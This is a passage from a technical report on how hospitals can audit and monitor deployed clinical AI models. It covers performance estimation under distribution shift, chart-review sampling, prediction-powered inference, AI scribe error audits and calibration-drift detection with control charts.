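That gives 670 correct alerts and a PPV of 31%. If instead a faulty sensor caused all the extra alerts and none of them were correct, PPV would be 240 out of 2,180, or 11%. The same alert count is consistent with a PPV of 11%, 14% or 31%, depending on what the hospital assumes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a method for estimating performance when the patients and the event rate both change. It reduced the error of standard estimates by up to 66% on real data, but it also relies on assumptions, including that only some of the features shift.

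### Disagreement with other models

A hospital can also run other models on the same patients and measure how often their answers differ from those of the vendor's model. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this at Stanford for an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the brain. They could see only the product's answers, not its internals. They trained five models on 18,370 public head scans and ran them alongside the product on 2,919 scans from Stanford.

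| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Errors were four times as likely when the models disagreed, so disagreement is a useful reason to look at a scan again. Agreement does not rule out an error, because all five other models agreed with the product on 138 (23%) of its 592 errors. The published counts imply that the product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, and that all five other models also missed 117 of those. The shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeds.

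In the test set, 45% of the scans showed a bleed, compared with about 17% in a recent count of Stanford's routine work. Reviewing negative results improves accuracy less when bleeds are rare. At a bleed rate of 5%, 98% of the product's negative results were already correct. Reviewing the negative results that all five models contradicted would have improved accuracy by 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases would have been reviewed needlessly. These figures assume that the reviewing radiologist is always right.

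Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect a decline, though they did not test this. A hospital can estimate accuracy from agreement only if the models make their mistakes independently. If they do, and each has an error rate *e*, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of scans, so a hospital that observes 18% disagreement can calculate an error rate of 10%. But if half of each model's errors fall on the same scans, models with that error rate disagree on only 10%, and the formula underestimates the rate at about 5%. Vendors don't usually disclose their training data, so the hospital can't rule out that its own models learned from the same scans as the vendor's and make some of the same mistakes.

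The method also requires a lot of work. Its performance levelled off only at about 10,000 labelled training scans, and four or five models did better than one.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that doesn't need separate models. It generates many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and records how much the most divergent version disagrees with the original on familiar data. It raises an alarm when the disagreement on new data is unusually high. The paper tests D3M on hospital records, among other data, and proves that under certain assumptions it detects harmful shifts without raising alarms over harmless ones. But D3M has to be built into the model during training, so a vendor could use it but a customer could not.

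### How outcome shift defeats every estimate

Suppose 100 alerts have a mean score of 0.30 and the score is a calibrated probability. The estimated PPV is 30%, and about 30 of the patients have sepsis. The hospital then introduces a protocol that halves the risk of sepsis for every kind of patient without changing the model's input data. About 15 of the next 100 flagged patients have sepsis, but the mean score for all 100 is still 0.30, so the estimated PPV is still 30%.

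The other methods do no better. The number of predictions above the confidence cut-off is unchanged. The mix of patients is also unchanged, so every old case has a weight of 1 and keeps its outdated label. Five other models trained on older patients agree with the vendor's model as often as before. The control chart shows a normal number of alerts, and MMD detects no difference between the two sets of scores. More data would not help, since even 100,000 alerts would only make the same wrong estimate more precise.

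Li and colleagues state that nobody can determine performance from unlabelled data without assumptions that link old cases to new ones. A better method cannot remove this limit, because the data lack the necessary information. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) likewise says that label-free estimation is feasible only under additional constraints. It assumes that the change affects the inputs but not the labels, as when a scanner wears out.

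### When to act on a warning

A hospital should act on some warnings before it can estimate the model's accuracy. If lactate results have disappeared from the model's inputs, the hospital should restore them, and pause the alerts if that will take long. If staff get more alerts than they can answer, the hospital should also consider pausing them, as Michigan did.

Estimates are most useful when labels are slow or expensive and the hospital knows what has changed. MOVAL was built for situations like a scanner upgrade, where the images change but the disease does not. Acting on a rough estimate would be better than waiting years for missed cancers to appear. For sepsis, reviewing 100 charts may take only a week or two, and the result is more useful than an estimate that could be off by 20 points. Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels, which seems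 the right role for most of these methods.

Before relying on an estimator, a hospital can test it on the hospital's own past data. For each past month, it calculates the estimate and compares it with the true figure from the labels. If the estimates were off by up to four points over a year, a three-point drop is within the usual error, but a ten-point drop deserves a review. This test covers only the kinds of change that happened during that year.

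Li and colleagues recommend a manual review when the estimated performance falls below the acceptable level, when the measures of confidence disagree, or when the estimated share of cases moves far from its old value. The hospital should review cases before it changes the threshold. In Scotland, raising the threshold was the right response to a jump in alerts, and the researchers could use cancer diagnoses to set the new one. In the spring of 2020, raising the threshold until alerts returned to their usual number could have suppressed warnings about patients who were deteriorating. A good performance estimate is never a reason to cancel a planned review, because the estimate would look just as good after an outcome shift.

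## Estimating accuracy from a small number of reviewed cases

After an outcome shift, a hospital can measure how well a model performs only with new labels. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to read a chart, reviewing 10,000 patients takes 2,500 hours. Manual labels also vary between readers, sites and styles of report, according to *Who labels best?*, a study of CT reports on pulmonary embolism.

Patients the model did not flag get the least attention. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider an AI that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law does not yet allow. The usual audits compare the AI's answer with a radiologist's report, which these X-rays would not have. Staff rarely report adverse events involving medical devices, so those reports would not replace these audits. Nash and colleagues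 suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal.

Without such a sample, a hospital's estimates are subject to *verification bias*, the error that arises when the model's output influences which patients get a proper check. Suppose a sepsis model flags 600 of a month's 10,000 patients. Of the flagged patients, 150 have sepsis, and so do 94 of the other 9,400, so the true sensitivity is 61%. Staff examine everyone with an alert and find all 150 cases. Nobody looks for sepsis in the rest, and only 31 of the 94 missed cases are discovered. The hospital therefore calculates a sensitivity of 150 out of 181, or 83%. PPV is still correct because it depends only on the flagged patients.

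### Reviewing 300 charts

The hospital does not know the true numbers, but it can estimate them from two random samples. It reviews 100 of the 600 alerts and finds 25 cases. PPV is therefore 25%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 34% (by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula in small samples). It also reviews 200 of the 9,400 unflagged patients and finds 2 cases. That is 1%, which suggests 94 missed cases in all. Since 25% of 600 alerts is 150,

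estimated sensitivity = 150 / (150 + 94) = 61%.

This estimate is right mostly by luck. Finding one more case among the 200 charts would have changed it to 52%, and finding one fewer would have changed it to 76%. The exact 95% interval for 2 cases in 200 is 0.12% to 3.57%, which corresponds to 11 to 335 missed cases. Sensitivity could therefore be from 31% to 93%, even if the figure of 150 were certain.

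Reviewing more alerts would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the patients who were not flagged. If the hospital reviewed 800 unflagged patients and found 8 cases, the range would still be 45% to 79%.

### Choosing which unflagged charts to read

Most missed cases probably have scores not far below the threshold, so it makes sense to look harder there. Suppose 1,400 of the unflagged patients scored just below the threshold and 84 of them have sepsis, while the other 8,000 include only 10 cases. The hospital reviews 100 patients from each group. Each reviewed patient in the first group stands for 14 patients, and each in the second for 80:

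missed cases = 14 × cases found just below the threshold + 80 × cases found among the rest.

If the reviewers find 6 cases in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 84 missed cases. Without the weights, 6 cases in 200 charts would wrongly give a rate of 3%, 282 missed cases and a sensitivity of 35%.

The precision is best if the number of reviews in each group is proportional to

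group size × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the expected share of cases in the group. Here that would mean 108 and 92 reviews, so the even split is close to ideal.

Sometimes the records can narrow the search further. Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If only 1,000 unflagged patients had both, all 94 missed cases must be among them, and the hospital can draw its 200 reviews from that group. The table shows how much the estimate would vary if the hospital repeated each audit many times, with the number of flagged cases fixed at 150.

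| Where the 200 charts come from | Middle 95% of sensitivity estimates |
|---|---|
| All 9,400 unflagged patients | 39% to 100% |
| 100 just below the threshold, 100 from the rest | 44% to 84% |
| The 1,000 patients with a culture and antibiotics | 54% to 71% |

The second row shows how well the design works when low-scoring patients really do have few cases, but the hospital does not know in advance that they do. Finding no cases in 100 low-scoring charts is compatible with a rate as high as 3.6%, which would mean 290 more missed cases. A cautious interval from a single audit still extends down to about 28%. To raise that lower limit, the hospital has to read more low-scoring charts, which is tedious because nearly all of them will be negative.

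The third design misses patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, because its definition counts only those whom clinicians tested and treated for infection. The hospital would be wise to also take a few dozen charts that don't meet the definition and have a doctor judge whether each patient had sepsis.

### Combining reviews with predictions

The hospital may also have a cheap guess at the label for every patient, for example from a language model that reads the chart. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses these guesses for the whole group and the reviewed cases to correct them. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the result still refers to the true outcome and not to the predicted one. In its basic form,

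estimate = average prediction for unreviewed patients + average of (label − prediction) for reviewed patients.

Suppose the language model marks 150 of the 500 unreviewed alerts as sepsis, or 30%. Of the 100 reviewed alerts, it marked 31 as sepsis, while the reviewers found 25 sepsis cases. The model's rate was 6 percentage points too high on the reviewed alerts, so the estimated PPV is 30% − 6% = 24%.

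The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided that the reviewed patients are a random sample of the same group. But poor predictions can make it less precise than the reviews alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving the predictions a weight *λ*:

estimate = average label + *λ* × (average prediction for unreviewed − average prediction for reviewed).

With *λ* = 0, the hospital ignores the predictions, and with *λ* = 1 it gets the basic form. If there are *n* reviewed and *N* unreviewed patients, the best weight is

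*λ* = covariance of label and prediction / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the prediction).

If the language model in the example found 23 of the 25 true cases and wrongly marked 8 of the other 75 patients, the best weight is 0.59.

| Method | Estimated PPV | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews alone | 25.0% | ± 8.5 points |
| PPI with *λ* = 1 | 24.0% | ± 7.3 points |
| PPI with *λ* = 0.59 | 24.4% | ± 6.1 points |

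The hospital would have to read about 193 charts to get a margin of 6.1 points from reviews alone, so using the language model here saves nearly half the reading.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule of thumb for this saving in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. When unreviewed cases far outnumber reviewed ones, the number of reviews needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. They tried the method on three existing datasets and calculated how many labels a study would need to detect a given difference.

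| Quantity to estimate | Labels without predictions | With the best predictor | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of two types of pancreatic cell | 785 | 306 | 0.98 |
| Average blood pressure | 187 | 142 | 0.26 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 1,334 | 1,296 | under 0.05 |

(The saving in the first row is below 98% because there were only 500 unlabelled cells.)

The most worrying result for a hospital is the one for melanoma, where the predictor had a respectable AUROC of 0.83 but saved only 38 labels out of 1,334. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and when an event is that rare, most positive predictions are wrong even if the ranking is good. The vendor's own score already gives the hospital a prediction for every patient, but it would have the same problem for sepsis.

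A language model that reads charts could do better if it rarely marks patients without sepsis as having it. Among the unflagged patients, 1% of whom have sepsis, a language model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity has an *R*² of 0.27, while one with the same sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has an *R*² of 0.81. The hospital should therefore measure the language model's false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point before paying for it.

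### Reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong

Reviewing more charts just below the threshold is a simple form of *active testing*, which means choosing the cases to label according to how much each is likely to reveal. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the term. It also describes the difficulty that such a choice creates, since cases selected because the model may be wrong about them are not typical. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) sets out the usual starting point, a pool of *N* unlabelled cases and a budget for labelling only some of them. The target is the average error that the tester would find by labelling them all:

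average error = (1/*N*) × Σ *L*(model's prediction, label),

where *L* measures how wrong a prediction is, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Weights can remove the selection bias. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine active testing with PPI. With a single predictor, their estimate is the average over all cases of

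*f* + (*Y* − *f*) × *ξ* / *π*.

Here *f* is the prediction (with its weight *λ* already applied), *Y* is the label, *π* is the probability of reviewing that case, and *ξ* is 1 if the hospital reviews it and 0 if not. When the hospital reviews a case that had a 10% chance of review, it multiplies the correction by ten to account for the nine similar cases it didn't review. The best *π* is proportional to the expected size of the error, up to a maximum of 1.

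The method estimates averages, such as an error rate, and does not directly cover AUROC. Brawand and colleagues compared it with purely random labelling in 47 combinations of dataset, cost and budget. The method's 90% intervals contained the true value about 91% of the time and were on average 20% narrower than those from random labelling. With random labelling, a hospital would need roughly 56% more reviews to get intervals that narrow. Basic PPI with the cheaper predictor made the intervals 5% wider.

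Only one of the four datasets was clinical, and it was partly artificial. A language model wrote summaries of laboratory results from real hospital records, and the researchers paired some summaries with records they had altered. Two other language models then judged whether each summary matched its record. The labels show where the researchers made changes, not what a doctor would object to. The budgets also exclude the labels needed beforehand to learn where errors are likely. A hospital that reviews only 300 charts may not have enough to set some aside for this.

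Active testing saves few reviews if the hospital guesses wrongly where the errors are. After an outcome shift, a model may be confidently wrong about patients who used to be easy, and a plan that selects charts by the model's uncertainty will seldom pick them. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but an error found in a chart with a 0.5% chance of review gets a weight of 200, so the estimate can jump from month to month. Setting a minimum review probability for every patient limits these jumps. The computer should also draw the charts and record the probabilities. If a doctor picks interesting cases by hand, *π* is unknown and the estimate can't be corrected for how the cases were chosen.

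### Deciding whether the result is bad enough

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should turn such estimates into formal tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose first testing whether the data have changed and, if so, testing whether performance has changed too.

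A hospital can test a performance score *M* in two ways. One test compares the current score with the score before deployment, and raises an alarm if the data show that it has fallen by more than a tolerated amount *τ*. The other compares the current score with a fixed minimum, and raises an alarm if it is lower. A hospital whose silent trial found a positive predictive value (PPV) of 32% might tolerate a fall of 7 percentage points under the first test, or require at least 25% under the second. The second test is easier to run because it needs only new labels and doesn't rely on an uncertain baseline.

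The first test, as Dolin and colleagues set it up, doesn't demonstrate that performance has held up, although they call it particularly useful for that purpose. Both tests assume that the model is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes a failing model more likely to pass. Suppose the minimum acceptable PPV is 25% and the true PPV has dropped to 18%. With 100 reviewed alerts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital would detect the drop a little less than half the time. A hospital that wants proof of good performance has to start from the opposite assumption, that the model is unacceptable, and keep it only if the whole interval for PPV lies above the minimum.

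An average can also stay the same while the model gets worse for some patients and better for others. To detect this, Dolin and colleagues propose marking each reviewed prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the joint pattern of patient features and correctness has changed. The test could reveal, for example, that errors have shifted to the cancer ward. It needs more labels than estimating an average does, and they list the scarcity of labels as an open problem. They name several possible remedies, including active labelling and *surrogate labels*, such as billing codes or laboratory results that stand in for the true outcome. They warn that surrogates can be noisy and get worse over time.

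### Labels extracted by a language model

Language models can now read reports and notes and produce a surrogate label for every patient. It is tempting to treat these labels as the truth, but small error rates can do great damage. If a labelling model has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and the true event rate is *r*, the apparent rate is

*s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*).

In the month with 150 flagged and 94 unflagged sepsis cases, a labelling model with *s* = 90% and *c* = 98% would mark 144 of the 600 flagged patients as septic. That gives a PPV of 24%, close to the true 25%. It would also mark 271 of the 9,400 unflagged patients as septic, although 186 of them are healthy. The vendor model's sensitivity would then appear to be 35% (144 out of 415) when it is really 61%, and the hospital might switch off a decent model because of errors in the labels.

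To correct for the language model's labelling errors, people review a random subset of the charts it has labelled. The hospital should sample flagged and unflagged patients separately, since the labelling errors may differ between the two groups. For example, a note that mentions a sepsis alert might lead the language model to mark sepsis whether or not the patient had it, which would make the vendor's model look more accurate than it is.

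The reviewers should not see the model's answers. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves* used a language model to search 9,622 radiology reports for patients without brain disease, and a doctor then checked a random sample of 471 reports without seeing the model's results.

Even with a reviewed subset, missed cases are hard to count because they are rare. The hospital could read all 271 unflagged charts that the language model marked and find about 85 true cases. It would still have to sample the other 9,129 unflagged charts, which contain about 9 more. If it read 200 of those and found no cases, the share of them with a case could still be as high as 1.8%, or 167 cases, and the vendor model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 64%. Assuming that the language model finds as large a share of cases among unflagged patients as among flagged ones would narrow the range. That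 assumption is risky, because a case that staff were slow to recognize may also be less well documented in the notes.

Even if a report is read perfectly, labels taken from it will reproduce the radiologist's mistakes. At Guy's and St Thomas', radiologists had missed 11 of the 81 clots that the software correctly flagged. Labels taken from their original reports would have counted those 11 as false alarms and lowered the measured PPV from 87% to 75%.

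### Auditing products that write text

Some vendor products generate text instead of calculating a score. An *AI scribe*, for example, drafts the visit note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Dolin and colleagues leave such products out of their proposal, but random sampling and weights also work for these products. The hospital needs a definition of an error instead of a label.

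*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) uses three types of error. An *omission* is a clinical detail that came up in the consultation but is missing from the note. A *hallucination* is information with no basis in the recording, such as "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain. A *factual inaccuracy* contradicts the recording, such as one week of symptoms instead of one year. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a factual inaccuracy from another test, in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

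Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) add two more types in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. An *accidental inclusion* is something a person said that the note gets wrong or attributes to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. *Bias* is a choice of content that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. Reviewers also need a severity scale, because a wrong dose should count more than an omitted remark about computer skills.

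Taylor and colleagues tested one scribe at the University of California, Davis, where doctors rated 356 drafts from their own visits. Draper and colleagues played recordings of eight consultations with actors to seven commercial scribes. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) did the same with 14 simulated visits and five scribes, one of them free. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that uses video as well as audio.

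| Study | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 0.4 errors per note; 5.3% of notes had one that risked serious harm |
| Draper and colleagues | median of 1 to 6 omissions per note, depending on the product |
| Anderson and colleagues | 16.4 errors per note, 3.0 of them with potential for moderate to severe harm |
| Kornblith | 67% of summaries had at least one error |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | 2% of data points were wrong |

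The rates of 0.4 and 16.4 differ by a factor of 40, probably mostly because the errors were counted differently. Anderson and colleagues checked each note against a list of key elements and counted every one that was missing or wrong. At Davis, doctors answered a short survey, typically about four hours after the visit, and a note with five omissions counted once. People also find it hard to notice what is absent. An error rate therefore means little without the checklist used to produce it, and a hospital can compare two products, or one product's results from two different months, only if it uses the same checklist. The average also depends on which products are included. Without the free scribe, Anderson and colleagues' average of 3.0 potentially harmful errors falls to about 2.2.

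A hospital should report errors by type and severity, because the most common errors are not individually the most dangerous. In Draper and colleagues' test, omissions made up 84% of all errors, but only 5% of them were severe, compared with 19% of hallucinations. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the severe errors because there were so many of them.

A test with a few scripted conversations can reveal a bad product but cannot give an error rate for a hospital's own visits. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes a test in which 20 government-approved scribes each processed two simulated conversations, and all 20 had problems with accuracy. With only two conversations, the results depend heavily on the script. Draper and colleagues, for example, found a median of five errors in notes on a skin rash and none in notes on a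 headache.

To estimate its own error rate, the hospital should sample real visits at random, drawing more heavily from difficult ones such as those with an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe copied 8 of the interpreter's 10 mistakes about the patient's words into the note, and another copied all 10. Suppose 200 of a month's 2,000 notes come from interpreted visits. Reviewers find an average of 1.8 errors per note in 50 of these and 0.6 in 100 of the others. Weighting each group by its share of the month's notes gives 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.72 errors per note. The plain average of the 150 reviewed notes would be 1.0, because interpreted visits are overrepresented in the sample.

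The margin of error depends on the number of doctors as well as the number of notes. At Davis, 19 of 356 drafts had a serious error, which gives an interval of 3.4% to 8.2%, or about 260 to 620 of the 7,545 drafts from the two-month pilot. But the 356 drafts came from at most 31 volunteers, most of whom rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Notes by the same doctor resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. A hospital can allow for this by resampling by doctor rather than by note when it calculates the interval.

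Software can count doctors' corrections to every note, but these counts are an unreliable measure of the scribe's accuracy. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects the doctors' habits more than the quality of their drafts. Doctors left 15% of the drafts untouched. A fall in edits could mean that the scribe has improved or that doctors have stopped reading carefully. To tell which, the hospital has to check both the draft and the signed note against the recording. Errors in the draft show how accurate the scribe is, and any that remain in the signed note can reach a patient.

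A second language model can count the errors in every draft note, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) can correct that count using a sample that doctors have also checked. For example, the model might find 0.9 errors per note over the whole month. If it found 0.8 per note in a sample of 100 and the doctors found 1.3 in the same notes, the doctors found 0.5 more per note, so the corrected estimate for the month is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 errors per note.

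## Detecting calibration drift as outcomes arrive

A chart review measures how well a model worked in one month. A hospital that keeps collecting labels, by hand or from its records, can also detect *calibration drift*, a change over time in the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Most methods for detecting drift require predicted risks, so the hospital first has to convert a score like Epic's into probabilities.

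### Why the risks go wrong before the ranking

Suppose a resistant infection spreads through the region and multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by 1.5. (The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk.) A patient's 10% risk rises to 14.3%, and another's 40% risk rises to 50%. The model still predicts 10% and 40%, which are now too low, but the second patient is still at higher risk than the first, so the AUROC barely changes. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, calculated for a model of early mortgage repayment that raising everyone's odds more than fivefold would change the AUROC by only 0.0034.

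A change damages the model's ranking of patients only if it raises the risk of some patients more than that of others. Some changes do, but many hospital changes, such as a prevention programme or a new rule for coding a diagnosis, shift the risk of nearly all patients in the same direction.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a steadily rising or falling event rate. By the final period, a model that was never updated still ranked patients as well as the updated ones, with a C-index (the survival version of the AUROC) of 0.81. Its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but its intercept moved further from zero at every step. The simulation changed only the event rate, so ranking would not be expected to worsen. In real data, more than the event rate can change. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University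 thesis, found that all its models increasingly overpredicted as event rates fell. Its models of acute kidney injury drifted in different ways when the links between predictors and outcome changed.

The table shows three kinds of drift for patients at three levels of predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Odds rise by half | Slope falls to 0.7 | Curve bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3% |
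| 10% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 7% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 28.0% | 45% |

In the first case, the calibration intercept rises from 0 to 0.41 (the logarithm of 1.5) and the slope stays at 1. In the second, high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low. The AUROC will also fall, because the true risks of high-scoring and low-scoring patients are now closer together. In the third, the errors go in different directions, and the intercept and slope can both look almost normal. To find these errors, the hospital has to draw the *calibration curve*, which plots observed risk against predicted risk. The *integrated calibration index* is the average distance between this curve and the predictions across all patients.

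Monthly AUROC is also noisy. Xu simulated a mortgage model that its owner would retrain every year, holding its calibration slope fixed and letting only chance and the mix of loans vary. These two factors reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variation in AUROC (with an interval of 57% to 100%). The slope, however, depends on the scale of the predictions. When Xu doubled every log-odds, the estimated slope fell to 0.50 and the AUROC did not change. If the slope changes abruptly right after a vendor's update, the hospital should first ask whether the vendor changed the scale.

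### The trap of checking every month

If a hospital tests a stable model's calibration each month at the usual 5% level, the probability of getting through 24 months without a false alarm is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The hospital therefore has a 71% chance of wrongly concluding at least once in that time that the model has drifted. Xu's simulations show the same problem with confidence intervals. When the true slope never changed, all 36 monthly 95% intervals contained it in only 14% to 18% of runs.

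Testing all the data since go-live each month, instead of only the latest month's, makes the tests overlap. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm over 24 months to roughly one in four, but the chance still grows with every further test. Testing less often is not a good solution either. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of forecasts but notices after six months that they are badly biased. If she tests then, the result is invalid because she chose the time after seeing the data. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out, so the full-year test could miss it.

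The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 24 monthly tests, each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. For 1,000 patients a month at a predicted risk of 5%, the correction raises the number of events needed for an alarm from about 63 to about 72. The hospital has to decide in advance how many tests it will ever do, counting every measure it tests each month. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that ten independent 5% tests on the same occasion give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a comparison of five detectors that look for changes in data, found that the correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes.

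### Adding up observed minus expected events

A control chart like the one for alert counts also works for outcomes. Each month, the hospital subtracts the expected number of events, *E* (the sum of the predicted risks), from the observed number, *O*. If the model is calibrated, *O* − *E* varies around zero with a standard deviation of

√(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is each patient's predicted risk. For 1,000 patients at 5%, *E* is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.9. With limits at three standard deviations, the chart signals when there are 71 events or more, or 29 or fewer. Because *E* comes from the current patients' predictions, a month with sicker patients does not cause an alarm as long as the model recognizes that they are sicker.

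This chart forgets each month as soon as it is over. If the true number of events rises to 60 a month, the chart will take about 12 months on average to signal. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart remembers. It starts at zero, and each month

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *O* − *E* − *K*).

The allowance *K* stops the sum from creeping up by chance, and the usual choice is half of the smallest rise worth detecting, here 5. Sixty events a month add 5 to the sum on average. With an alarm line at 22, the chart takes about 5 months to signal, less than half as long, and both charts would give a false alarm for a rise only about once in 30 years or more. A second sum running the other way detects a fall. (A fall can also mean that the alerts are working, since a case that staff prevent counts against the prediction.)

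*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a CUSUM that can detect changes in calibration slope as well as level. It needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can run it on a vendor's model. For each patient, it adds the logarithm of a ratio to a running total: the probability of the actual outcome if calibration has changed in a specified way, divided by its probability if the model is right. Separate charts detect odds higher than predicted, odds lower than predicted, predictions that are too extreme and predictions that are too modest. At each step, the method simulates 5,000 sets of outcomes from the current predictions and sets the alarm threshold so that a calibrated model would cross it with a chosen probability, such as 0.5%.

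In simulations at that setting, a calibrated model set off a false alarm every 205 to 234 steps on average, but with one case per step, a tenth of the runs had a false alarm within 41 steps. When the true odds were double the predicted ones, the chart signalled after an average of 37 steps with one case per step and 20 steps with three. Detection at a hospital is likely to be slower, because Franck and colleagues spread the predictions evenly between 0 and 1, and a case with a predicted risk of 5% provides less than half as much information about a doubling of the odds as an average case in their simulation.

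The height of the alarm line determines the trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models by subgroup, tested three heights on 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases. Each run had a shift halfway through. The tool processes data in batches, labelled "windows" in the table.

| Alarm line (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | Average delay | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
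|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

Doubling the line's height removed four fifths of the false alarms, but the tool missed three more shifts and took about a window and a half longer to detect the others. That looks like a good trade-off, at least for staff who have to investigate every alarm. But the delay figures include only the shifts that the tool detected, and it missed seven even with the lowest line.

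### A calibration curve that keeps moving

A control chart can show that there are too many events without showing which predictions are wrong. In 2020, Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and others at Vanderbilt devised a system that tracks the whole calibration curve. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) said it was meant to alert health IT teams when a model deteriorates, replacing recalibration on a fixed schedule, which research had found inefficient and sometimes harmful. The simulation of changing event rates supports that finding, because updating the model while the event rate was constant moved its intercept and slope further from their targets than leaving it alone did.

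The system starts with the calibration formula from the first section, with intercept *a* and slope *b*, and adjusts both after each outcome. In the simplest version of such an adjustment,

*a* becomes *a* + *η* × (*y* − *q*),

*b* becomes *b* + *η* × (*y* − *q*) × logit(*p*).

Here *p* is the model's prediction, *q* is the risk that the current curve gives for that prediction, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and *η* is a small step size. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 5% for a patient, and *η* is 0.01. If the patient develops sepsis, *a* rises by 0.0095 and *b* falls by 0.028. If not, *a* falls by 0.0005 and *b* rises by 0.0015. These steps cancel out as long as five in a hundred such patients develop sepsis, but the curve moves if eight in a hundred do. The Vanderbilt system adjusts the step size with a standard algorithm called Adam, because steps that are too large make the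 curve follow noise and steps that are too small make it lag behind.

Each patient's estimated calibration error is the distance between the prediction and the moving curve. A second algorithm, *adaptive windowing* (Adwin), keeps a window of recent errors and splits it in many different ways into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would easily explain, it discards the older part. The Vanderbilt version raises an alarm only if the errors have grown.

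The window that remains contains patients from the new situation, whose data the hospital needs for recalibration. In the group's simulations, these windows consisted mostly of patients from after the drift had begun, and the system detected drift accurately in both the simulations and its case studies. Choosing a window by hand is difficult. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which describes a model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients, explains that a short window contains too few patients and a long one can't keep up with fast changes. Its developers chose a window of 2,000 patients. At a sepsis rate of 4%, a window of that size would include only 80 cases.

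In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the system on ten years of surgical data from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They used 2013 operations to train three models, which predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models over about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. All three lost calibration and accuracy. The system led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The unplanned readmission rate had fallen from 9.3% to 7.3%.

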